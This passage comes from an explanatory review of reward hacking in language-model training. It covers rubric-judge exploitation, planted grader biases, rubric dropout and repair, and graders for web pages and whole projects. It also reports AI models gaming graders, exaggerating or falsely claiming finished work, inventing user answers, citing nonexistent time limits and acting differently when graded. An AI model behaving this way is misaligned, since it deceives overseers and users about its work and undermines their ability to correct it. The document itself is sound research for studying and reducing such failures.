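They also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. At intervals they put the rubric into the model's prompt, had it write replies, and then measured how likely the model was to write the same replies without seeing the rubric. This likelihood grew as training taught the model what rubrics ask for. Under the weak judge, it stopped rising or began to fall partway through training, always within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so a developer could stop training there.

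In the same test, the panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. It could already meet most of the criteria, but only when it was shown them. In training it saw only the question, so much of what it learned was probably how to guess what rubrics tend to reward.

### Three recurring mistakes

The researchers collected 53,447 cases from the four runs in which the judge wrongly gave credit, and had GPT-5.4 explain each error in one sentence. The explanations fell into three groups.

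In 36.0% of cases the judge counted a criterion with several parts as met when the reply satisfied only some of them, as in the ankle example. In 34.6% it credited the reply with something it had not stated, such as a reason the model never gave. In the remaining 29.4% it accepted a related concept or a passage on the right topic in place of the specific claim.

These proportions barely changed during training or between subjects. They were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. The strong judge therefore made fewer mistakes of every kind, and the model trained under it did not move on to a fourth kind. This differs from the Qwen Team's software repairs, where the model found a new route to the answer after the team closed the old one. The comparison is rough, because the three groups are broad enough to hide a new trick, and a trick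 that fooled the whole panel would not appear.

The panel is also only three models, whose verdicts may be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks per subject, using a measure that weights passes and fails equally and gives 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79 and 81. The strong judge scored 80 in both subjects, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure the strong judge was as good as the panel members, so some of the 15–28% exploitation under it may be disagreement between equally good graders. The rise under the weak judge is harder to attribute to such disagreement, because the HealthBench score, which came from a different grader and different rubrics, also began to fall.

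### Good marks for worse answers

A better judge can only apply the rubric as written. To test whether that was enough, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare replies from the medical model trained under the strong judge with replies from the original model. With the rubrics, the panel chose the trained model's reply on 85.8% of questions. Without them, it chose the original model's reply on 78.4%.

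The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, probably because of what the rubrics reward. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things a reply should contain, such as a particular fact or a warning to consult a doctor, and 8.6% went to avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of content criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell slightly. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

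*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints a rubric from the same collection that shows the problem. The question asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, and the answer is between 1 and 4, most often at 2 or 3. The rubric's 16 criteria require, among other things, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", two technical names for the injury at least twice each, a numbered list of anatomical factors, a separate section on the upper age limit, and brevity. A doctor who gave the answer in one sentence would fail most of the criteria.

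With training, the medical model's replies grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. Among replies to the same question, those that met more of the content criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. The model apparently made more false claims mainly because its replies were longer.

These are correlations. The judges that worked without a rubric were also told to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate reply. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they bias the overall rating against the trained model, so the drop in factual correctness matters more than the drop in the overall score.

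The strong judge reduced the damage. In a separate comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 under the weak judge and 0.31 under the strong one. But the original model still won most comparisons in every run.

HealthBench is a poor check on this problem because it is also a rubric, with 76% of its weight on what a reply contains. On HealthBench questions, the panel without a rubric rated the trained replies slightly worse overall than the original ones (4.41 against 4.64), although the HealthBench score had risen by almost half. Even with a better judge, $A$ would still include every reply that satisfies the rubric, including the bad ones.

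These results all come from models that are small and old by current standards, with one training run per setting. A stronger model might make fewer errors in long replies, or it might find more ways to raise its rubric score without giving better answers.

### Which flaws a model finds

With a real judge, it is hard to know which flaw a model is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this in June 2026 by planting the flaw themselves. Their test setting, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

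$$J_{\text{biased}} = J + \alpha b$$

$J$ is the ordinary score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the reply. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The four features were particular words, a tone of blessing, self-praise, and a fixed layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench questions and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They tracked the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see when the total kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell.

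Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

| Planted bias | Training tasks | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Blessing tone | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |

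The odds ratio compares how often good and bad replies had the feature in the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good replies. Features with low ratios took much longer to become common, perhaps because training was suppressing them along with the bad replies that contained them. Six runs are too few to establish this, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

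Once a model had found a bias, it usually spread fast. The exception was the layout, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The researchers suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the feature was too rare for the model to produce by chance in the time available.

Rewarding self-praise did the most harm. Training with the ordinary judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The flat bonus of 0.5 is large, since the researchers counted any reply scoring above 0.5 as a success. Real biases are usually smaller and mixed together, so the number of training steps the model took to find these biases doesn't indicate how fast a commercial model would find one.

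Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied flaws that judges already had. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions with a judge's verdict as the only reward. A separate program checked the model's answers against the correct ones without affecting the reward. Some judges accepted stock phrases that contained no answer. The model almost never wrote such phrases by itself, so the researchers first added some to its training examples.

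They could then predict which phrase the model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model wrote each phrase by how often the judge accepted it. This product estimates $h$, the chance of success through a loophole. In all 12 main runs where hacking occurred, the model first exploited the phrase with the highest product, while the phrase that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. All the hacking happened on hard questions, which is consistent with the earlier calculation about rare honest successes.

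In two further runs, the researchers blocked the phrase the model had exploited before. The model exploited another one instead, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. This is a small example of the nearest unblocked strategy problem, although the researchers had planted the replacement phrases too.

### Dropping criteria and repairing them

One response is to vary the rubric during training. In August 2026 Yang, Guo and colleagues, most of them also at Scale AI, proposed removing a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at every training step. All 16 attempts at a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. A template that satisfies a generic criterion such as "well-organized" earns nothing for doing so whenever that criterion is removed.

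They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored their replies to questions from HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and ResearchQA, a collection of science questions. Without dropout, the stronger model's score for the largest model on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

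The next table gives the stronger model's average score over steps 400 to 600, after the peak.

| Model size | HealthBench-Hard: none / 30% / 50% dropped | ResearchQA: none / 30% / 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Dropout raised scores by up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. The medical gain is doubtful because the largest improvement, from the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout, disappeared when the researchers repeated the run. The second run scored 23.1, the same as without dropout. The science gains are more convincing because they appeared at every model size and both dropout rates.

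Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropout left peak scores about the same in medicine and raised them by up to two points in science for the largest model. A developer who knew when to stop training would therefore gain little from dropout.

Rubrics often state one requirement several times. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group whole, which removes the requirement half the time. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in their comparisons. The 2.8-point gain was over the poor repeat run of ordinary dropout, and both grouped runs in that setting scored below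 the better ordinary run.

Dropout can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method that tries to add the missing criteria before training starts. One model tries to write a bad reply that gets full marks, a second checks that the reply really is bad, and a third rewrites the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For a question about the capital of France, a rubric that checks only for "Paris" would give full marks to a reply that places Paris in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the continent.

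The main test measured how often the rubrics gave the better of two replies the higher score, using pairs where the better reply was already known. Across nine sets of pairs, the repaired rubrics were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria. Most of the gain depended on having the attacking model write bad replies. When it only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7%.

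The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 everyday chat requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but it beat the next best method by at most 1.6 points. It also led on every measure that corrected for length or formatting, which the researchers call "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking. They did not measure hacking directly or train on medical or science questions.

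This approach uses an attacker model to find loopholes so they can be patched before training. The attacker's gains levelled off after a few rounds, so it was running out of new exploits. A model in training makes far more attempts and may find loopholes the attacker missed.

### The same task under a program and a judge

No published study appears to have trained one model on the same medical or science questions under both an exact grader and a judge. Lyu and colleagues had an exact checker for their mathematics questions but never used it as the reward. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares two additions to a program's score, a bonus from a judge and a correction that needs no judge. The correction did better on 10 of 11 measures for one model and 7 of 11 for another, while the judge's bonus generally led to higher ratings for response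 quality. Both versions kept the program's score, so the paper does not compare a program alone with a judge alone.

The closest comparison is in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), where a model had to explain why a piece of security software had allowed or blocked an action. The software bases each decision on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. Because these features have only 124,416 possible combinations, a program can work out exactly which ones settled any decision and score an explanation on whether it cites them.

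The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with different rewards and scored every version with the exact program. The model scored 0.731 before this training.

| Reward in training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Judge (Claude Haiku) | 0.865 |
| Program that checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Program that checks whether the cited features include the decisive ones | 0.692 |
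| Program that checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |

Training with the judge worked as well as training with the exact program, but training with any of three cruder programs was worse than no training. Two of those programs had no penalty for irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite about eight features when three were enough. The program that checked only the decision gave full marks to nearly every attempt, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

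On this task, the outcome depended on whether the grader overrated something the model could easily produce, which a program could do as readily as a judge. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the outcome before training by testing how often each grader ranked a worse explanation above a better one. The judge did this 9% of the time and tended to give slightly low scores.

The judge's task was easy, though. It only had to choose from a list which features an explanation cited, and a program compared them with the correct ones. The judges in the medical study had to decide whether a reply made a specific claim, often without a list to choose from. Also, only one run used the judge.

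Some science questions have exact answers, so a fairer test would not be hard to build. One RubricHub question asks for the probability that a die shows a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. A program could check the answer, 1/2, but the rubric has 16 criteria, one of which requires at least four numbered sections with headings.

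## Web pages, user requests and open-ended projects

The judge of a medical answer can at least read all of it. A web page or software project also has to work when somebody uses it, and a grader usually examines only part of it, so a model can raise its score by improving only that part.

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team graded three kinds of work for which it had no adequate tests: web pages, everyday requests from programmers, and whole projects built from a written specification. The paper compares graders in RL only for web pages. For the other two, models learned from a fixed collection of finished work, so they could not try a trick and learn whether it would be rewarded.

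### Longer code for a judge that couldn't click

The team's first judge of web pages received the source code, some screenshots and a checklist. The checklists averaged about 26 items across 671 tasks. About 38% of the items were about whether the page worked, and the rest covered content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The judge scored each item from 0 to 10, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt.

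In RL, models learned to write more and more styling and script code, because judges of this kind scored longer code higher. Suppose a sign-up form should reject an invalid email address. A screenshot of the empty form doesn't show whether it does, so the judge has to work it out from the code. A long script full of checks may look convincing even if an error stops it from running.

The team then built a judge that operates the page. A model reads the page and the checklist and writes a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries them out in a real browser and records the screen. A judge then marks the checklist using frames from the recording and the source code. Models trained with this judge scored higher on tests than models trained with either of two judges that did not operate the page, and their code stayed about the same length.

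Having the grader operate the page brings its scores closer to what people want, which removes the reward for padding without a separate penalty. Penalising long code instead would have been a patch of the kind in Yudkowsky's story, and a model could have looked for another way to make a page seem elaborate.

Some room for loopholes remains. The program plans every action before the first click, so the judge can't follow up on anything odd. A contact form that displays "message sent" without sending anything would look correct in the recording. The judge also has the code and might notice, but code misled the earlier judges. The team reports on the length of the code but doesn't report searching for other tricks.

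The best evidence that the pages improved is the team's human evaluation. The team had a version of Qwen-Plus make four attempts at each task, filtered the attempts with the interactive judge, and trained the model on those that remained. The model's score in the human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its score on an automated benchmark rose by 36 points, but that is weaker evidence, because the benchmark uses the same kind of judge and repeated runs of one model differed by as much as 30 points. Selecting among four attempts also leaves much less room to exploit a judge's mistakes than RL does.

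### Why a judge that ranks models well can be a poor reward

The Qwen Team also compared the first kind of judge with people, and the results differed greatly depending on what was compared. When the judge ranked eight models by their average scores, its order was close to the human one, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between 0.71 and 0.79. The judge and the people therefore agreed on the order of 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models.

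On single comparisons, the judge agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, over 15,698 comparisons. The paper calls this "battle agreement" but does not define it. Each comparison is probably between two models' pages for the same task, since 671 tasks with 28 pairs each would give 18,788. If every comparison had a winner, random guessing would agree with people half the time, and a judge that did worse than that could hardly rank the models so well. So the measure probably treats a tie as a third possible verdict. Random guessing would then agree about a third of the time, and the judge would be barely better. But if people often called two pages equal and the judge almost never did, the judge could still be right about most pairs with a clear winner. The published figure isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

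A judge can rank models well even if its single verdicts are poor, because its mistakes average out over many tasks. If a judge preferred the better model's page only 55% of the time, and its mistakes on different tasks were independent, it would still have a more than 99% chance of favouring the better model on most of 671 tasks.

RL depends on individual verdicts. Each attempt gets credit for scoring above the average of the other attempts at the same task. Those attempts all come from one model, so they tend to be more alike than pages from eight different models. Random mistakes in the verdicts partly cancel out over thousands of tasks and mainly slow training down. A consistent mistake, such as a preference for long code, pushes the model in the same direction in every update.

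The Qwen Team makes a similar distinction. A grader that selects good examples from a large pool only has to keep out most of the bad ones, but a grader for RL has to rank attempts consistently and spread out its scores. A judge that gives every attempt the same low mark is therefore useless for RL, even if its criticism is justified.

### What users' reactions can teach

Users are usually the best judges of whether a piece of work meets their request, but they seldom give scores. The Qwen Team therefore inferred users' judgments from their next messages. It collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work. Qwen-Plus then labelled each round (one user message and the assistant's full response) according to what the user's message implied about the assistant's previous response.

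The team ended up with 535,737 labelled rounds. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users complain when something goes wrong and otherwise tend to move on to the next request.

The labelling model was highly confident about 82% of the negative labels but only 19% of the neutral ones. More than half of the complaints concerned faulty execution, as when a user wrote "I don't see the delete button on the page". Another 21% concerned misunderstandings, and 6% concerned unrequested changes, such as new colours that the user wanted reversed. Tests written in advance would rarely cover such changes.

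Training made stretches that users approved more likely and stretches they rejected less likely, and it treated neutral stretches as ordinary examples to imitate. The resulting model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated everything, and 28.1% compared with 14.8% on an internal benchmark. The internal result is more convincing, because models can look up the fixes for SWE-bench tasks and the team did not separate clean passes from hacked ones here. On SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model still failed, a judge rated its communication 26.5% better, so it may also have learned to explain problems more clearly.

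Deleting the rejected stretches lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because a rejected response still contains a lot of competent work.

The signal depends on users noticing flaws. If a user misses a flaw in a response, the round usually counts as neutral and the model learns to imitate the response. If the user finds the flaw five rounds later, the labelling rules attach the complaint to the most recent response instead of the one that caused it. These users were senior engineers, who probably notice more flaws than most people would.

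The team chose not to train a separate model to predict users' reactions, because it expected a stronger model to exploit the gap between the predictions and what users want. Recorded reactions avoid this, since the assistant in the recordings was not adapting to the labels. But the team wants to move towards continuous learning from live use. An assistant trained this way could avoid complaints either by fixing faults or by describing its work so favourably that users didn't look for them.

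### An agent that inspects whole projects

A specification for a whole program leaves most of the details open, so a test suite written in advance can't cover every way an attempt might fail. The Qwen Team instead used an agent as the grader. It turns the specification into a checklist, examines and runs the code, and gives an overall score. To check the agent, the team used 104 project-building tasks with up to four attempts each by various models, and treated the original project's test suite as an approximate standard.

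Early versions of the grader failed in ways that a model in training could have exploited:

- They often read the code without running it, so plausible but incorrect code passed.
- When they did run tests, they mostly tested single functions and could miss that the program as a whole did not start.
- Some repaired bugs before scoring the project, or argued that a failing test didn't matter.
- Some ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, which lets the model that builds the project also set its own exam.

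The team revised the instructions to counter these habits one at a time. The share of tasks on which the grader picked the best attempt rose from 58% to 67% over four versions, then fell to 60% when a fifth version added a long list of prohibitions. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the grader and the fourth version, the share was 70%, and the grader ordered about four in five pairs of attempts correctly.

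High scores were weaker evidence of quality than they seemed. The instructions defined a score of 8 as good enough overall, but projects that Opus 4.7 scored at 8 or above passed 62% of the original tests on average, and the 30 projects that it scored at 10 or above passed 72%. Some of the failed tests may check details that the specification never mentioned, but probably not all of them do.

For the training experiment, one of the team's strongest models built projects from specifications and the same model then graded them, so it may have overlooked its own typical mistakes. Qwen 3.6 Turbo learned from the results and took a test without network access:

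| Training examples | Number | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.4 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Projects scored 8 or above | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| All usable projects, ungraded | 19,050 | 24.8 |

The grader added about 2 points when the number of examples was the same, and using all the examples without grading them added about 3. This is modest evidence that the grader can tell better projects from worse ones. It is unclear whether it could still do this in RL, where a model would get many attempts at finding what the grader overlooks.

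### Goblins in a released product

A loosely defined reward has already gone wrong in a widely used product. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, typically in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training for "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. OpenAI had designed a reward signal to encourage that personality's playful style.

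The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. To find the cause, OpenAI compared RL outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs that mentioned these creatures higher.

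OpenAI unknowingly rewarded mentions of goblins. Its reward signal favoured some playful answers that happened to contain them, and training made goblins more common. Wang and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect by adding a bonus for particular words to a judge's score.

OpenAI applied the signal only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that prompt. It believes that later stages of training can spread such a habit because they reuse some of the model's own outputs as examples to imitate. When it searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and identified similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

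OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered that personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, which Willison (2026) published. It forbids the model to talk about the six creatures listed above "or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. The general phrase is a sensible precaution, because a model forbidden to mention only those six might switch to similar animals.

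This fault did little harm, and people caught it because the words were easy to notice. Users complained about the model's manner and employees reported its mentions of goblins, but no test score had dropped. A reward signal that slightly favoured confident-sounding answers would have been much harder to spot.

### Work that looks finished

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that training has produced a more serious habit of this kind. It draws mostly on Greenblatt's own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, or stopped early and reported that they had finished. On very hard tasks they also cheated without making this clear. These problems mostly appeared in work that was large, difficult, unlike ordinary programming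 or hard for a program to check.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks side by side, so that a user could interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It did not make the tasks interruptible or test anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the model said it had not.

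Cheating was most common on very hard tasks with no clean automatic grader. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of task. Cheating was also more common when it closely resembled a legitimate step. For example, someone developing an attack on software may reasonably simulate one part of the attack while working on another, but the models sometimes presented a mostly simulated attack as complete.

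Greenblatt thinks the main cause is the way companies grade hard-to-check tasks in RL. Suppose a project has ten parts, and a judge notices when a part visibly fails but often overlooks a missing one. An attempt that tries the hardest part and fails will then score lower than one that omits it without saying so. Training on many such projects would teach a model to skip the parts where failure would show. This fits the medical experiments, where a growing share of the new credit from the weaker judge was undeserved. It also fits Greenblatt's observation that the models tended to skip the trickier parts and write narrow tests that were likely to pass.

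The explanation is still a guess, because Greenblatt could not see the training. Some of the failures may reflect a lack of skill. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, the limited amount of text that a model can work with at once. It may have learned to stop early because running out meant failing the task in some training environments. Greenblatt is also unsure how much of the behaviour would remain if companies fixed the grading in all their current training tasks.

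Greenblatt's attempts to stop the early finishing look a lot like a series of patches. Opus 4.5 often ignored an instruction to work thoroughly. When it had to go through a checklist before stopping, it skipped steps. When it also had to get a review from another copy of the model, it sometimes answered the criticism by citing a time limit that did not exist. Greenblatt then had a program block the exit until the model stated that it had completed the checklist, and it sometimes did so falsely. Further rules and separate reviews eventually solved most of the problem but made the work slower and more bloated. No training took place between these patches, so the model was not learning to get around them but already had many ways to justify stopping.

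The reviewers are much like the judges that companies use as graders in training. They often missed cheating unless their instructions named the kind to look for, and sometimes even then. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better in their written reports, so a grader with the same weaknesses would have rewarded them.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks about as hard for future models as Greenblatt's tasks were for the models of April 2026. For work on which experts often disagree and checking is little easier than doing, Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist, because companies have the strongest incentive to fix problems that their customers can notice.

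These observations come from one person's experience with unusual work. Greenblatt often gave the models very hard tasks and left them to run for a long time without supervision. Greenblatt expects that people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming see these problems much less. Opus 4.6 seemed to cheat more than Opus 4.5, but at about the same time Greenblatt had switched to tasks that make cheating more likely. Some users told Greenblatt that Codex exaggerates less.

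### Overselling in ordinary coding sessions

The research group Transluce followed up on Greenblatt's essay by counting similar behaviour in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) covers 8,600 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from Transluce's own work. It defines overselling as giving a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work when the agent had the information to give an accurate one. It counts a case as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

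In one severe case, the agent was supposed to ask the user a series of questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking was broken and gave sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer for each one, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. This is consistent with Greenblatt's much higher rates, because most of these sessions were presumably closer to everyday programming, where Greenblatt expected fewer problems.

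The figure is probably also too low as a measure of overselling in general. Claude Opus 5 judged each session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the severe cases. This review could remove false alarms but couldn't add cases that the first judge missed. Transluce also found it hard to detect what an agent had left out, and for similar reasons it did not try to measure laziness. The count could easily miss work that an agent skipped without saying so, which was one of Greenblatt's main complaints.

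### Honest reporting in system cards

AI companies also examine honest reporting in system cards, the documents they publish to describe their tests of a new model. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published one for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the card describes how the model fails when it works unattended and how its behaviour changes when it detects that it is being graded. This change is a problem for any test of honesty, because a model that recognises the test may report more carefully than in ordinary work.

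The system card also covers ordinary work. Anthropic reviewed 886 real sessions from inside the company and found six recurring kinds of failure, according to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026). For example, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* attributes these failures to weak judgment, honesty and diligence, not to a lack of ability. Greenblatt had reported similar habits in earlier Claude models.

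In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator Zvi concluded from OpenAI's system card that GPT-5.6 Sol had "a lying problem". OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests, such as requests to help commit fraud, more safely than Sol, but this finding doesn't cover how honestly Astra describes its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

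Anthropic's list of failures and Zvi's verdict each describe a single model, so they can't show whether Greenblatt's forecast of a large improvement within a year is coming true. Even running the same test of honest reporting on each new model could mislead, because Greenblatt found that models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their abilities. As models improve, the test's tasks get easier for them, so the rate of dishonest reports can fall even if the newest model is no more honest about the hardest work it attempts.

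## Whether loopholes can be closed as fast as they are found

Developers have closed many of the loopholes described so far, but some models then exploited others. Researchers disagree about whether people can keep closing loopholes as models improve. Pessimists think that a scoring rule nearly always has another flaw and that stronger models will find it sooner. Optimists point to how much simple fixes have achieved.

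### Rewards that nobody can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to train on a stand-in for what people want. They call the stand-in the proxy reward and what people want the true reward. A policy is a way of behaving, such as a robot's rule for choosing which rooms to clean. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward that policy $\pi$ earns and $J_2(\pi)$ the average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

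$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Suppose a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 point, so the true reward is the number of clean rooms, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so training on the proxy would favour the worse policy.

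A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen can also rank a worse policy higher if the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans the same rooms every day, the proxy and the true reward never put two policies in opposite orders. But if it cleans only the attic, on a random 60% of days, it averages 0.6 on both measures. If it cleans only the kitchen, every day, it scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks this better policy lower.

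Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general rule. When policies can act at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. This holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum. Other unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, but language models choose their words partly at random, so the first result is more relevant to them.

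The theorem implies that a grader will almost always overrate something, but it doesn't cover whether the model can find what is overrated. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call their own definition arguably too strict. EleutherAI's deliberately faulty graders were about as hackable as graders can be, yet small models barely learned to exploit them.

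### Whether training reaches the loophole

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies how the hacked share, the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks, changes during training. If training follows the grader's verdicts exactly, the overall chance that an answer is accepted can only rise, but the hacked share can rise, fall or stay the same.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model succeeds honestly with probability $s$, hacks with probability $h$ and otherwise fails, and that training adjusts a separate setting for each of the three outcomes. Then the ratio of hacks to honest successes changes at the rate

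$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{h}{s} = (1-s-h)(h-s)$$

The ratio grows when $h$ is larger than $s$ and shrinks when $h$ is smaller, so the more common route to reward gradually replaces the other. If a model hacks 4% of the time, training eliminates the hacking when the model's honest success rate is 60%, but eliminates the honest work when that rate is only 2%. This is only a rough guide, because a real language model doesn't have a separate setting for each outcome.

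### Why patches might fall behind

Pessimists expect $h$ to rise as models improve. Some hacks depend on a flaw in one kind of task, like the Lean bug that DeepSeek's model exploited on some competition problems but never on physics. Others are general methods, such as looking for the answer key. A general method earns reward on many tasks, so training reinforces it repeatedly, and the model can apply it to tasks it has never seen. If the method also scores better than honest work, the model behaves as intended only until it discovers the hack. Patches make the hack harder to find, but it still scores better than honest work.

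Longer tasks also allow more sequences of actions. An agent with ten options at each step has ten billion ways through a 10-step task and $10^{100}$ ways through a 100-step one. People can't inspect that many, while each generation of models searches them more effectively. The evidence that length itself increases hacking is mixed. Agents speeding up graphics code hacked more after 100 steps than after 10, but Thaman found much less hacking on chains of very simple tasks than on harder chains of the same length.

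The deepest problem may be that graders have too little information about what people want. Nobody can list in advance every answer they would reject. People can label only a limited number of examples for a judge or monitor, while the model gets feedback from the grader on every attempt. The model can therefore learn the grader's mistakes faster than the grader learns what people want. The medical rubrics fit this argument, since even an accurate judge rewarded worse replies when the rubric left out most possible faults.

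This limit may be far away, though, and present systems fall well short of the best achievable. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, almost any language model would have classified breaking into another company's systems as unacceptable, but no such judgment affected the agents' scores. Some of their tasks may also have been impossible, and they apparently had no accepted way to report that.

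### A right of appeal

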